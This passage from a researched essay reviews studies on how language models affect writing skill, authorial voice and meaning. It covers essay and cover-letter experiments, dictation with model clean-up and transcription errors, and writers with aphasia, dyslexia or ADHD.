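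The poor recall in the first three sessions is the most believable result, and it is not very surprising, because people remember sentences better when they wrote them than when they accepted them. The students who used Google quoted their essays about as well as those who used nothing, so having a tool did not seem to harm recall. But Stanković and colleagues point out that quoting one sentence is a poor test of learning. The study's researchers also asked students about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

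Lower connectivity during a task is not evidence of lasting harm. Someone who takes the lift has a slower pulse than someone who climbs the stairs, but that doesn't mean the lift has weakened their heart. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that the study could not address long-term effects. More connectivity may reflect deeper engagement, but it may also reflect inefficient thinking or overload.

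Only the fourth session provides evidence about what happens after the tool is removed, and it had just 18 participants. None of them rewrote a familiar essay with the same tool as before, so the study can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. The students who had always written unaided also had more practice at it, which might explain why their brain activity differed.

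### Better essays without more knowledge

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested what students learned about their subject. They asked 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, to read about artificial intelligence and teaching methods and then write an essay about education in 2035. The students read and wrote for up to two hours without AI, then had an hour to revise. For the revision, they were randomly assigned ChatGPT, a human writing expert, software that checked the essay against a list of criteria, or no extra help. The researchers restricted ChatGPT to giving advice so that it would not write the essay.

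The ChatGPT group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, including the one with the human expert. But Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the groups learned about AI in education, or in how well they applied their knowledge to AI in healthcare.

This is weaker evidence of harm than the paper's title suggests. With 25 to 35 students in each group and ten questions in each test, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in knowledge, perhaps 0.7 standard deviations or more. The students had also done most of their reading before they got any help, so ChatGPT could do little to help or hinder their learning. The researchers did not test whether the students could write a better essay alone afterwards.

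The records of how students worked are more suggestive. During revision, the ChatGPT group kept moving between the chatbot and the essay, while students without help returned to the reading materials more often. Fan and colleagues worry that this is "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave the model to monitor and evaluate their work. Working this way could also be sensible when the goal is a better essay.

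### What happens to voice and meaning

An essay can get better marks and yet no longer say what its author meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini and 45 to write alone. About half of those with access used the model lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of the text.

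The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were just as satisfied with the results. The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among heavy users. Their essays also closely resembled each other, while light users' essays varied about as much as those written alone.

These participants, like the adults doing fractions, chose how to use the model, so heavy use may not have caused the blander essays. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and would perhaps have taken no clear position even without it.

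A second part of the research avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

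The researchers measured the changes by converting each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region that contained no human essay. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas students revising their own work typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 per cent.

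Embeddings also respond to style, so these distances probably overstate how much the meaning changed. But some individual edits did change the meaning. One student had written that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh their "cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edit reversed the student's reason, kept her conclusion, and dropped "perhaps".

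The expert's comments may have encouraged the models to go beyond grammar, although the essays generally changed even more when the models worked without those comments. All three were also small, fast models rather than their makers' strongest, and stronger models may follow such instructions more faithfully.

This complicates the advice to delegate only the language. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) classes language editing as routine delegation, which does not normally affect the author's judgement. Delegation becomes cognitive when the author uses a model's output to decide what to claim, and she must then be able to understand, justify and defend the claim herself. In the self-driving car scenario, the student asked only for routine help but would have had to defend a reason she did not hold. Writers who delegate only the language therefore still have to compare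 the result with what they meant.

Sameness is a problem for readers and whole fields more than for any one writer. A teacher would learn less from thirty clear essays that make the same case than from thirty uneven ones that disagree. Fourie cites research in which AI made individual stories more creative but the set of stories less varied. He also cites a study in which a model's suggestions pulled Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

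### How examples can teach

Unlike the research above, *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could write better alone after using a model, and its results are surprisingly favourable. The 2,238 adults in the experiment first edited a poor cover letter and had a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. One group then practised on a new letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, another practised alone, and a third did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote another letter without AI.

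The group that had practised with AI did best, scoring 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone. It was still 0.41 standard deviations ahead on a similar test the next day. Yet the AI group had worked less during practice, making roughly a quarter as many keystrokes. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, about two-thirds expected practice without AI to teach more.

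This is probably because the tool supplied good examples. Learners may agree that "less is more" but struggle to apply it, and it becomes clearer when they see "I am writing to express my sincere interest in applying for" turn into "I would like to apply for". In another experiment, with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues showed one group an AI-written letter that participants could not edit. That group later wrote as well as people who had practised with the tool, and 0.37 standard deviations better than people who had practised alone, despite spending over two minutes less on practice than either group.

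A complete solution can teach writing better than it teaches fractions, perhaps because a finished letter shows most of what makes it good, while an answer like 5/4 doesn't show the steps that led to it. *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval* (2026) offers less direct support. Learners who had worked on recipes improved by about 15 per cent when they wrote instructions for assembling furniture. But all five versions of the training worked about equally well, so it's not clear which part taught them.

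The cover-letter gains are real but modest in practice. GPT-4o produced the main scores by rating how well each letter followed the five principles that the AI tool had applied. When human readers chose which applicants to interview, they preferred letters from the AI group 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the group that practised alone. A third experiment compared AI with feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. Participants who had used AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher in the final test, but human readers were equally likely to choose applicants from either group for an interview.

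The task also required little new thought, because participants were improving a bad letter whose facts were already on the page. They didn't have to work out what they believed or build an argument. The experiments show that people can learn to write clearer sentences after a few minutes with a model's example, but not that someone who lets a model draft every essay for a year will learn to argue. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could have diminishing or even negative effects.

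### Trying first or asking first

If examples teach and composing helps people think, the obvious compromise is to write something first and then give it to the model. Fourie recommends this and gives two reasons why the reverse order could be harmful. He suspects that an author who reads a model's draft first will favour later versions that resemble it, especially if she is unsure of her argument. She may also stop revising too early. Suppose another attempt would take 10 units of effort now and the improvement to the paper would be worth 12 units later. The attempt is worth making, but if she values later benefits at only 70 per cent of immediate ones, she counts the 12 as 8.4 and stops. Stopping is easy because the model's fluent draft already gives her something to submit, which a blank page would not.

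Fourie says that nobody has tested either effect on scholars, and the experiments on other writers provide only indirect evidence. Lira and colleagues cite earlier maths research in which people learned more when they tried alone before using AI than when they used AI first. In their own experiment with professional editors, everyone wrote a letter alone before revising it with help, whereas in the experiment with 2,238 people, the AI group had the tool from the start of practice. People learned from AI in both experiments, but the comparison groups differed, so the results do not show which order is better. Fan and colleagues had everyone write first, so their study cannot compare the orders either.

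The Hechinger Report suggests that delaying AI until after some thinking and drafting "could be a sweet spot", citing the students in Kosmyna's experiment who wrote alone before switching to ChatGPT in the fourth session. It adds that researchers need to test this further, and the weaknesses of that session are a good reason to do so. There is also some evidence that making a first attempt alone offers little protection. In a persuasion experiment that Fourie describes, people who reasoned privately about some data before hearing an adviser's interpretation were only slightly less swayed by it, and the difference could have been due to chance.

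The best order probably depends on what the writer already knows. Fourie notes that complete beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling alone, while people with some preparation may gain from struggling first. A pupil who has never seen a cover letter, for instance, can't reasonably be expected to write one without an example. But a fluent draft is a risky example for someone who can't yet judge its quality.

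A single paragraph shows what the order might change. Suppose a historian wants to explain why a mill took in less wheat in 1896. She has the mill's accounts and a railway freight book. In the model-first version, she gives both to a model and gets this:

In 1896 the mill took in 40 per cent less wheat than in 1895, as drought reduced harvests across the district. Railway records suggest that some farmers also sold their wheat elsewhere.

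She checks the figure, shortens the second sentence and moves on. The paragraph reads well, and drought is the explanation she has seen in other books.

In the other version, she starts with rough notes, which she could equally well dictate:

> Mill down 40%. Drought? But the freight book has MORE wheat going to the port than in 1895. Odd if the harvest failed. New railway line that spring. Better prices at the port? Haven't found any.

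She notices the problem because she has to put the drought and the freight book side by side. When she asks a model to criticise the notes, it points out that farmers might have been selling grain left over from 1895. She had not thought of that, so she checks some farm inventories and finds that the barns were nearly empty. Only then does she ask for a finished paragraph:

> In 1896 the mill took in 40 per cent less wheat than in 1895. Drought is an unlikely cause, because the railway carried more wheat to the port than the year before and farmers had little old grain to sell. They may have found better prices at the port, although there is no known record of those prices.

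She compares this with her notes to make sure the model has kept her "may". The model wrote nearly every word of the final paragraph, as it did in the model-first version, so the amount of typing is a poor guide to who did the thinking. This time, she found the conflict between the records herself and can explain why she rejected the drought.

The example is invented. A good model might have identified the conflict immediately, particularly if she had asked for rival explanations instead of a paragraph. Writing the notes also took time. If she had only wanted to describe how the mill weighed its grain, she would have discovered little by writing it herself, and she could have let the model write the first draft.

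## Dictation: speaking the text and letting the model clean it up

A writer who wants to set down her own account first, as the historian did, can say it aloud instead of typing it. Speaking can be up to three times as fast as typing on a phone (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, *Say What?*, 2026), but the transcript used to need a lot of tidying. *StepWrite* (2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft Word's dictation tool in which people's sentences averaged 63 words before editing and 19 afterwards, largely because the raw text lacked punctuation. A language model can now do most of this tidying in seconds, but it also makes choices that the speaker may not notice.

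### From speech to finished text

In March 2026, an established author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, described how he writes many of his posts. He dictates a detailed rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini model with samples of his past writing and an instruction to preserve his voice, and then edits the result.

An invented example shows who decides what at each step. A clinic manager dictates part of a report:

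> Since March it's all online booking, and missed appointments went up, no, down, by a fifth I think. And some of the older patients just stopped, um. Anyway, the nurses like it.

A model cleans up the transcript:

> Since we moved to online booking in March, missed appointments have fallen by a fifth, because some older patients have stopped booking. The nurses like the new system.

The manager chooses all the content and wording as she speaks. The speech recogniser, which turns her recording into a transcript, should add nothing, but it has to guess at unclear words. If it writes "fifteen" for "fifty", the sentence still makes sense, so the error is easy to miss.

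The model makes more choices. It rightly drops "up, no" and "um", but it also drops "I think", which turns an estimate into a statement of fact. It completes the manager's unfinished sentence with a guess, but she had been about to say that older patients had stopped phoning. It also joins two separate observations with "because", adding an explanation she never gave. She can correct these changes when she edits, but only if she notices them, and they are easy to miss because this version reads well and gets most of the facts right.

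Rambler, a research tool that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rambler in the Wild*, makes changes of this kind by design. It automatically removes hesitations, completes broken sentences and smooths transitions. Completing a sentence or linking it to the next can require guessing what the speaker meant. The LessWrong author also leaves larger decisions to Gemini. He changes his mind halfway through, goes back to add to an earlier section and leaves himself reminders, and Gemini helps sort this out. Because he gives Gemini the recording itself, he has no word-for-word transcript to check the result against unless he asks for one.

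### Errors in the transcript

Researchers usually judge transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the speaker said. Riegel and colleagues cite rates below 5 per cent for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on English test recordings. Even a 5 per cent rate would mean about 50 mistakes in a 1,000-word draft.

Their own study suggests that such mistakes can matter. They observed 919 programming students describing small tasks to a model so that it would write the right code. Students could type or speak their instructions, and could correct the Whisper transcript before sending it. On the first of three problems, 52 per cent of students who typed succeeded on their first try, compared with 35 per cent of those who spoke and did not correct the transcript. The second problem showed a similar gap, but the third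 showed no clear difference. Students who corrected their transcripts did not differ significantly from those who typed, but there were too few of them (26 to 35 per problem) to show that correcting closed the gap. Because students chose whether to type or speak, the groups may also have differed in other ways.

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text that matches nothing in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites research that found unsupported text in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts, and more often in recordings with long pauses. The link with pauses is a concern for dictation, because people who compose aloud often stop to think. The paper also cites research in which a version of Whisper produced text for 40 per cent of recordings that contained no speech.

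To build the dataset *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven speech recognisers on recordings of companies' calls with investors. They paid people to mark invented text, meaning words with no counterpart in the audio. Depending on the recogniser, between 21 and 44 per cent of the transcripts contained some. The researchers deliberately picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

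Many of the recognisers' inventions were short phrases such as "okay" or "thank you". But even among recognisers that mostly added harmless filler, a language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions severely distorted the meaning. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise nearly perfect, so even a generally accurate transcript still needs checking.

Giving the recording directly to a language model, as the LessWrong author does, can still produce invented text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two models that take speech as input. They rarely invented text on cleaner recordings, but did so in up to 20 per cent of examples from noisier phone calls.

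Speakers are also unlikely to catch errors as they appear. In *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, Liang, Al Madi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 university students as they dictated social media posts. The students spent only 7 to 11 per cent of their speaking time properly reading the text, and nine said they avoided looking at it so they wouldn't get distracted. They therefore had to do most of their checking afterwards, and for that 15 of the 20 preferred a version that a model had reworded and shortened by about a fifth. One student, though, complained that it sometimes conveyed "a different meaning from mine". The study did not measure how many changes of meaning the students missed.

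### Two authors' experiences

The LessWrong author finds that Gemini's version is close enough to his own voice to need only light editing. His view has some outside support, since a moderator reported that four of his posts, which he had edited to varying degrees, all scored zero on the forum's detector for AI-written text. But the detector responds to features of the text, so its scores don't show whether the posts say what he meant.

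A second author at first reported much the same. He gave Claude his transcripts and some of his past writing, mostly to get rid of stuttering, and had not noticed it adding or omitting points. By then he had written two-thirds of a long series of posts this way. He later reported that, on rereading, he found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless". They still gave him a skeleton to build on, but he rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

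He blamed his dictation more than Claude. His posts explained complicated ideas to readers who lacked his background, and he had left out too much of the explanation. When he first read the transcripts, he judged them by whether they would have helped him three months earlier. They would have, but almost none of his readers knew as much as he did then.

A speaker can easily miss gaps like these. In conversation, a confused listener looks puzzled or asks a question, but someone dictating gets no such feedback. When the speaker reads the text later, he can fill in the missing steps from memory without noticing that they aren't on the page. The model's cleanup may hide the gaps further by removing the hesitations where the explanation was thin. It can also make the text easier to read, as it did for Liang and colleagues' students, but they were reading their own thoughts, so their experience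 is little evidence of whether a stranger could follow the text.

The two authors' accounts are compatible, because the first may explain more as he speaks or have readers who share more of his background. Yang and colleagues found that 12 writers who used Rambler for up to ten days tended to speak freely when writing for themselves, as in a diary, but to dictate an outline first when writing for other people. One dictated five key points for a letter and had the model expand each from one sentence to about five. Such expansion can fill gaps, but the model then supplies much of the content.

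A model can instead ask the speaker for missing information. *StepWrite* tested this approach with 25 people, who wrote short emails by voice while walking or using their hands for something else. The tool asked one question at a time, such as whether they wanted to accept an offer, and wrote the email from their answers. Of its 375 questions, 78 per cent elicited information that stayed in the final email. People made about one edit per draft, compared with two when they used ChatGPT's voice mode and eight or nine with Word's dictation. However, writing an invitation took about four minutes with the questions and two and a half with either of the other tools.

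The speakers might have mentioned some of this information anyway, and they may have made few edits because they checked a fluent draft less carefully. An email to friends also needs much less explanation than an essay on a difficult subject. Still, questions like these could partly replace a listener while leaving the content to the speaker.

### Where transcription becomes rewriting

The two authors were responding to a new LessWrong rule that required writers to label text a model had written or substantially revised, so that readers could take the rest as the writer's own testimony. The first author asked whether he would have to label entire posts. A moderator replied that he had not had transcription in mind, and that a dictated post needed no label if the model edited it only lightly.

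The moderator distinguished light from heavy editing by how much the model changes. Line edits and changes to a few scattered sentences count as light, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs counts as heavy. A model may also suggest moving a section.

This rule is awkward for dictation because most spoken sentences need some change. A model that removes false starts from every line has arguably rewritten several sentences in a row, even if it has kept every claim. Adding "because" to the clinic manager's report would count as light editing, although it changes what she said. The moderators applied the rule flexibly. When the author proposed counting his own process as light editing, the moderator thought that was reasonable.

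Another moderator suggested a test based on meaning. A text fails if the author, when asked why he is so confident in some claim, might discover that the model wrote something he would not have said and does not believe. This is a better test for dictation, since it would catch the added "because". But it relies on authors to know what they endorse, and one moderator said that even some of the forum's established users had misjudged this.

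### Writing alone after dictating

Dictation most clearly helps people whose handwriting or spelling gets in the way of their ideas. Gillespie and Graham (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Interventions for Students With Learning Disabilities*, found that it improved the quality of writing by students with learning disabilities by 0.55 standard deviations. It may not help others as much. Haug (2016), in *The Effect of Speech-to-Text Software on Learning a New Writing Strategy*, describes an earlier study of 31 high-school students in which dictation improved the essays of those with learning disabilities but made no difference for the other students. For someone who can't type after a brain injury, dictation may be the only practical way to write.

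*Speech as a writing tool*, a Norwegian thesis, found that weak writers could not rely on dictation software for correct spelling and grammar, and that using it in front of a class could be embarrassing.

Most of these findings are about how people perform with assistance. Flütsch-Keravec's *Speech-to-Text Technology for Students with Dyslexia* (2026) also looked for changes over time, in an 18-week study of 118 ten- and eleven-year-olds with dyslexia. In one of the dictation groups, the 36 pupils produced longer and more accurate texts by speaking than by hand. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved over the 18 weeks.

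Haug tested unaided writing more directly. She gave 45 pupils of about the same age four lessons in persuasive writing, randomly assigning 23 to practise with the dictation software Dragon NaturallySpeaking and 22 to practise by hand. Later, everyone wrote by hand. The dictation group's quality scores rose from 2.8 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and the handwriting group's rose from 2.2 to 4.2. The gains did not differ significantly, although an experiment this small could have missed a moderate difference. Haug had expected dictation to teach more by sparing pupils the work of handwriting and spelling. She suggests it gave them other work instead, such as correcting the program's mistakes and remembering to insert punctuation.

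No published study appears to have tested how well people write alone after a period of dictating with a model's clean-up. Haug's pupils are the nearest comparison, but Dragon only transcribed what they said, so they still had to build every sentence. Someone whose model finishes her sentences gets less practice at that, though she still has to find her ideas and put them into words. She might also learn from seeing her speech turned into good prose, much as people learned from the AI-written cover letter. One second-language writer in Yang and colleagues' study reported learning new styles this way. To find out whether such learning makes up for the lost practice, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months dictating with clean-up, dictating without it, or typing, and then have them all write something alone.

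## Users with a cognitive or language impairment

A 75-year-old man wanted to write his autobiography but could not put the story together alone. A stroke eight years earlier had left him with aphasia, an impairment in producing or understanding language caused by brain damage. *Harnessing AI for aphasia* (Allen, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) describes how he worked on the book in ten weekly sessions with ChatGPT and a student speech therapist. He had it printed and gave copies to friends and family.

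The model was a cognitive prosthesis in the medical sense for him, because it replaced an ability he had lost. For people with dyslexia, it may make up for one that never fully developed. The experiments on learners compared people who used a model with people who practised without one. This man probably wouldn't have written a book without ChatGPT, so it helped him even if it taught him nothing.

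The right comparison also depends on the task. Users can manage some tasks without the tool. A year later, the same man was writing emails and social media posts without ChatGPT's editing. For other tasks, the alternative is another person's help. Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*, showed people with aphasia a prototype that turns broken speech into full sentences. The carer of a 62-year-old man told them that he wanted to talk to receptionists and order meals himself, rather than have the carer do it.

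### Two writers on LessWrong

James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College who has written on LessWrong since it began, told its moderators in 2026 that he had suffered a stroke two years earlier and had come to rely on AI when writing. Another user had said that language models were worse than people at metacognition (monitoring and judging one's own thinking). Miller replied that people working with AI are better at it than people alone, "certainly for humans who have some brain damage (as I do)".

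The other user agreed, and thought the same was true of people without brain damage, but only if they use the model skilfully, by asking it for a range of counterarguments and deciding for themselves which are valid. This is difficult because judging counterarguments is itself a metacognitive skill. Someone whose stroke mainly affected word-finding or stamina could still do it well, but someone with impaired judgement might not notice that they were doing it badly. Miller did not say which of his abilities the stroke had affected.

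Miller's claim is about performance with AI help, and it is plausible because any second reader will catch some mistakes. Readers also valued an AI-assisted article he had published in January, which earned 156 points in the forum's voting. But people can reason better with a model without getting better at judging their own reasoning, as the overconfident participants in the two studies of logical reasoning showed. Those studies did not focus on people with brain damage, and nobody has compared Miller's judgement with and without AI.

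In 2025, another LessWrong user described a milder version of the same reliance. They said their brain was "just kind of weird" and that they used Claude to translate their thoughts into "normal speak". As evidence, they pointed to two of their comments in the same discussion. The one they wrote with Claude had 13 upvotes and the one they wrote alone had 1.

Two comments are very little evidence, and upvotes show what readers liked, which may not be what the writer meant. The user also estimated that Claude did 40 to 50 per cent of their thinking, which is much more than translation. They did not mention a diagnosis. Many people find it hard to say what they mean, so a forum trying to treat impaired writers differently would struggle to decide who qualifies.

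### Dyslexia, ADHD and slow typing

Most studies of these users have measured whether they like a tool, and far fewer have measured what they can do with it or afterwards. In an early example, Goodman, Buehler and colleagues (2022) built LaMPost, an email editor for adults with dyslexia, on Google's LaMDA model. It could outline an email's main ideas, suggest changes and rewrite a passage as instructed, for example to make it more formal. Nineteen adults with dyslexia tried it for 25 minutes. They rated its usefulness 5.5 out of 7 on average, but 13 of them complained of inaccurate or irrelevant rewrites. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2022 were not yet good enough for these writers. They did not test whether people wrote better or faster emails with LaMPost than without it.

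Models have improved a lot since then, but research on how they affect writers with dyslexia has not kept up. Zhao, Cox and Xuanning (2025), in *The Use of Generative AI by Students with Disabilities in Higher Education*, surveyed 124 disabled students at a British university, many of whom had dyslexia, ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), dyspraxia or autism. The students used chatbots and rewriting tools for many academic writing tasks, and worried about wrong answers, subscription costs and accusations of cheating. Fewer than 2 per cent of the university's 7,188 registered disabled students responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

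*Technology-Based Writing* (2026) found that when students with dyslexia dictated their texts, speech recognition gave them wrong words that sounded like the right ones, so they had to add a round of corrections to their usual revising. These errors are unfortunate for them because people with dyslexia often confuse words such as "there" and "their" in their own writing.

The evidence on ADHD is mostly opinion. Zhao and colleagues describe one paper suggesting that AI's simplified summaries could shorten students' attention spans, and another arguing that AI helps students pick out the main ideas. *Understood* (2025) tested a mixed-reality system that gives adults with ADHD live summaries of a conversation and suggestions for what to say next. Some participants relied heavily on the suggestions. A clinician warned that people who used them "instead of thinking for themselves" might become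 worse at communicating. The designers had placed these functions outside the user's direct line of sight to discourage overuse, but they did not measure whether using the system changed how participants conversed without it.

Motor impairments that slow typing are a simpler case, because the person may have the whole sentence in mind and only lack a quick way to enter it. Goodman and colleagues mention software that expands abbreviations for people who type with their eyes. A user might enter "wylsc" and get "would you like some coffee", even if they meant cake. *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study of 12 people who used communication devices, mostly because they could not articulate speech. The participants liked the time and effort that AI-generated phrases saved, but found them too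 impersonal. Losing skills is less of a concern here, since the person still decides what to say and the model mainly saves keystrokes. That changes if the user starts accepting whole replies generated by the model.

### Compensating for a function or restoring it

Rehabilitation therapists distinguish compensating for a lost function from restoring it. After a stroke, a walking stick compensates for a weak leg, while exercises may restore some of its strength. Language tools can do either. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) reports interviews in which seven people with aphasia discussed several ideas for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tools. One would compensate by turning a few keywords into a sentence for ordering coffee. Another was a virtual therapist that would let people practise speaking.

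The same app can both help people practice speaking and speak for them. One of the six clinicians who discussed R-SPEAK imagined people using it for practice at home. They would say something, choose the best of the app's corrected versions and repeat it aloud. In a café, the same person could have the phone say the corrected version instead.

A tool that constantly compensates for an impaired ability may keep the user from recovering it. Suppose a woman with aphasia can find the word "kettle" if she searches for ten seconds, but her phone supplies it after two. If the searching helps her brain recover the word, she misses a little recovery each time the phone steps in. This is forgone learning, except that she would be relearning something she once knew.

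How much recovery a person loses by relying on a language model instead of practising depends on whether practice would have restored the ability. In the 1980s, psychologists tried to repair the effects of brain injury with repetitive computer exercises. Patients got better at the exercises, but not at other tasks. When practice helps so little, a person who uses a model instead has little recovery to lose. The risk is greater for abilities that respond to practice, and probably in the first months after a stroke, when people usually recover fastest.

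No controlled study appears to have tested displacement with language models. The closest evidence comes from the man who wrote his autobiography. In each session, he wrote for 25 minutes without ChatGPT and then for 25 minutes with it. Allen and colleagues counted his sentences and errors in both halves.

| | First five sessions | Final five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without ChatGPT** | | |
| Sentences | 36 | 9 |
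| Words per sentence | 10 | 13 |
| Errors per sentence | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| **With ChatGPT** | | |
| Sentences | 17 | 32 |
| Words per sentence | 35 | 22 |
| Errors per sentence | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The patient's writing with ChatGPT improved, while his unaided output fell from about 360 words to about 120. Displacement could explain the drop, but so could other factors. He always wrote alone first, so he may have learned to save his energy for the half of the session with ChatGPT, which produced more of his book. His topics also changed from session to session, and the therapist sometimes helped him even in the half without ChatGPT. The study had only one patient and no comparison group, so it can't separate these causes.

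Allen and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading. They suggest that he was attempting longer and more complex sentences, which took more effort, and that his falling number of errors might reflect a real improvement in language. But he made fewer errors mainly because he wrote less. If awkward phrasing counts as an error, he made slightly more errors per sentence at the end than at the start, and slightly fewer per word. The case is therefore weak evidence for either recovery or skill loss. He later made a habit of writing emails without ChatGPT's editing, which is mildly reassuring, although nobody tested how well he wrote them.

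A better study could give all patients the same therapy, but give some the tool immediately and others a few months later. Researchers could test everyone's unaided language just before the second group gets the tool. With this design, every patient would eventually get a tool that might help them order a meal.

### Errors the user cannot detect

One LaMPost user said that professional, casual and romantic versions of the same statement would all look the same to him, so if the tool offered to make a sentence more businesslike, he would accept whatever it gave him. Another user noticed that a rewrite had added a "nice patio" to his email. He deleted it, but wondered whether he would catch the next made-up detail.

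Aphasia makes this problem worse, because the model has to guess missing words. Adikari and colleagues tested how well models could repair 1,982 utterances from interviews with 180 people with aphasia. Human annotators had marked the wrong words and recorded what the speaker probably meant. The models filled the marked gaps, and the researchers used embeddings to score how close each result was to the annotators' version. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 80 per cent.

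That figure is hard to interpret because some serious errors barely lower the score. In one of the researchers' examples, a speaker meant "I don't feel good" and the model produced "I feel good", which scored 88 per cent. A harmless change from "kicked the ball" to "hit the ball" scored 87. Two speech pathologists rated 40 of the repaired sentences at about 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so such reversals of meaning were probably not the norm.

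Everyday use would be harder, since nobody marks the wrong words in a live conversation. If a man says "mother" when he means "father", the sentence still makes sense, so the model may not change it. Similarity was also lowest (75 per cent) for people with global aphasia, the most severe type, who most need the model to be right and are least able to check its output. It was highest (89 per cent) for people with conduction aphasia, who typically understand speech fairly well.

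People with aphasia and their carers who helped design R-SPEAK wanted it to show each sentence for approval, read the sentence aloud and include a button for reporting mistakes. These features should help, especially people who can't read easily, but one clinician pointed out that users still have to judge whether the output is right and cope with the amount of it. Brain injuries that affect memory or self-monitoring could make that impossible. LaMPost offered up to 15 versions of a passage to keep users in control, but 12 of the 19 users found this too many.

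### Voice, and how faithful unaided writing is

Text written with a language model can be correct and still not sound like the user. *AI helps stroke survivors find their voice* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) quotes a message that a man with aphasia wrote with ChatGPT to another client of the university's speech clinic. The message begins friendly and casual, but then praises the tool for "crafting thoughtful replies to comments and generally helping improve communication skills", which reads more like an advertisement than a message between two people. He may well have been happy with it, and without help he might have sent nothing. Six LaMPost users wanted the tool to learn from their writing or choices. That might solve the problem, but seven were uneasy about how the tool would read and store their personal data.

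The best reply to complaints about voice and meaning is that unaided writing doesn't always convey what the writer means either. One LaMPost user recalled sending an email and getting a phone call that evening from the recipient, who had no idea what he was asking. Another had written an explanation that readers mistook for anger. Before trying LaMPost, users rated how well they could express themselves in emails at 4.8 out of 7 on average. Afterwards, they rated how well they could do so with the tool at 5.5. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and people may rate a new tool generously when its makers are asking. Still, the difference suggests that many felt the rewrites brought their emails closer to what they meant.

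A fair test would therefore compare both the aided and the unaided text with what the person was trying to say. It should also consider how easily other people can spot the errors. A nurse who hears "I don't feel... um" will ask what is wrong, but one who reads "I feel good" probably won't. Broken sentences usually signal that something needs checking, and fluent text removes that signal. Unaided writing doesn't always give it either, as the email that seemed angry shows. An occasional hidden error may be acceptable in a birthday message if the person couldn't otherwise write one. When the text describes symptoms, the nurse should confirm the important points with yes-or-no questions.

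### Disclosure rules and disability

LessWrong automatically rejected an article that Miller had written with AI's help, even though the article disclosed this. When he asked for permission to publish it, he explained that he had had a stroke. A moderator was sympathetic but said Miller would have to put the text in a block labelled as AI-written.

The rule requires writers to disclose only what a model wrote, so nobody has to mention their health to comply. But a writer who wants an exception, or who fears that readers will think less of labelled work, has to give a reason, which may be medical. Similarly, a student with dyslexia whose tutor suspects her of cheating may have to reveal her diagnosis to explain why she used a rewriting tool. The disabled students in Zhao and colleagues' survey wanted training in how to use AI tools and a say in their universities' AI policies.

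The label was also difficult to apply. Miller first inserted an empty block above his article, but the site's software did not recognise the block. When he tried again, the site showed a message that he had already submitted the article. He said the process was hard for anyone who wasn't a programmer, and that ChatGPT had helped him work out what the block was. A rule like this gives an extra task to people who may already find such tasks harder than most.

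There is a good case for applying the rule to everyone. A stroke doesn't change how much of a text is the author's own testimony. If disabled writers were exempt from labeling, readers would lose that information, and writers would have to prove they were disabled to qualify. One LessWrong user suggested that Miller describe at the top of the article what he and the model had each contributed. This would tell readers what they need to know without revealing anything about his health.

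It would not stop the label from putting readers off. The same user expected few people to read the article if it was labelled only "LLM written", and warned that low votes might just mean that few had opened it. A writer who can easily work alone can avoid the label by not using a model, but someone who depends on a model cannot.

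## Skills already acquired: whether they fade and whether that matters

The man who wrote his autobiography with ChatGPT had lost some of his language before he used it. An experienced doctor or programmer who starts using AI has her skills, but may lose them if she stops practising. Almost no studies of language models have checked for this loss by testing people without AI before and after a period of use and comparing them with a group that didn't use it. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who used a different kind of AI, which searches video images for signs of disease.

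### Doctors working without their AI

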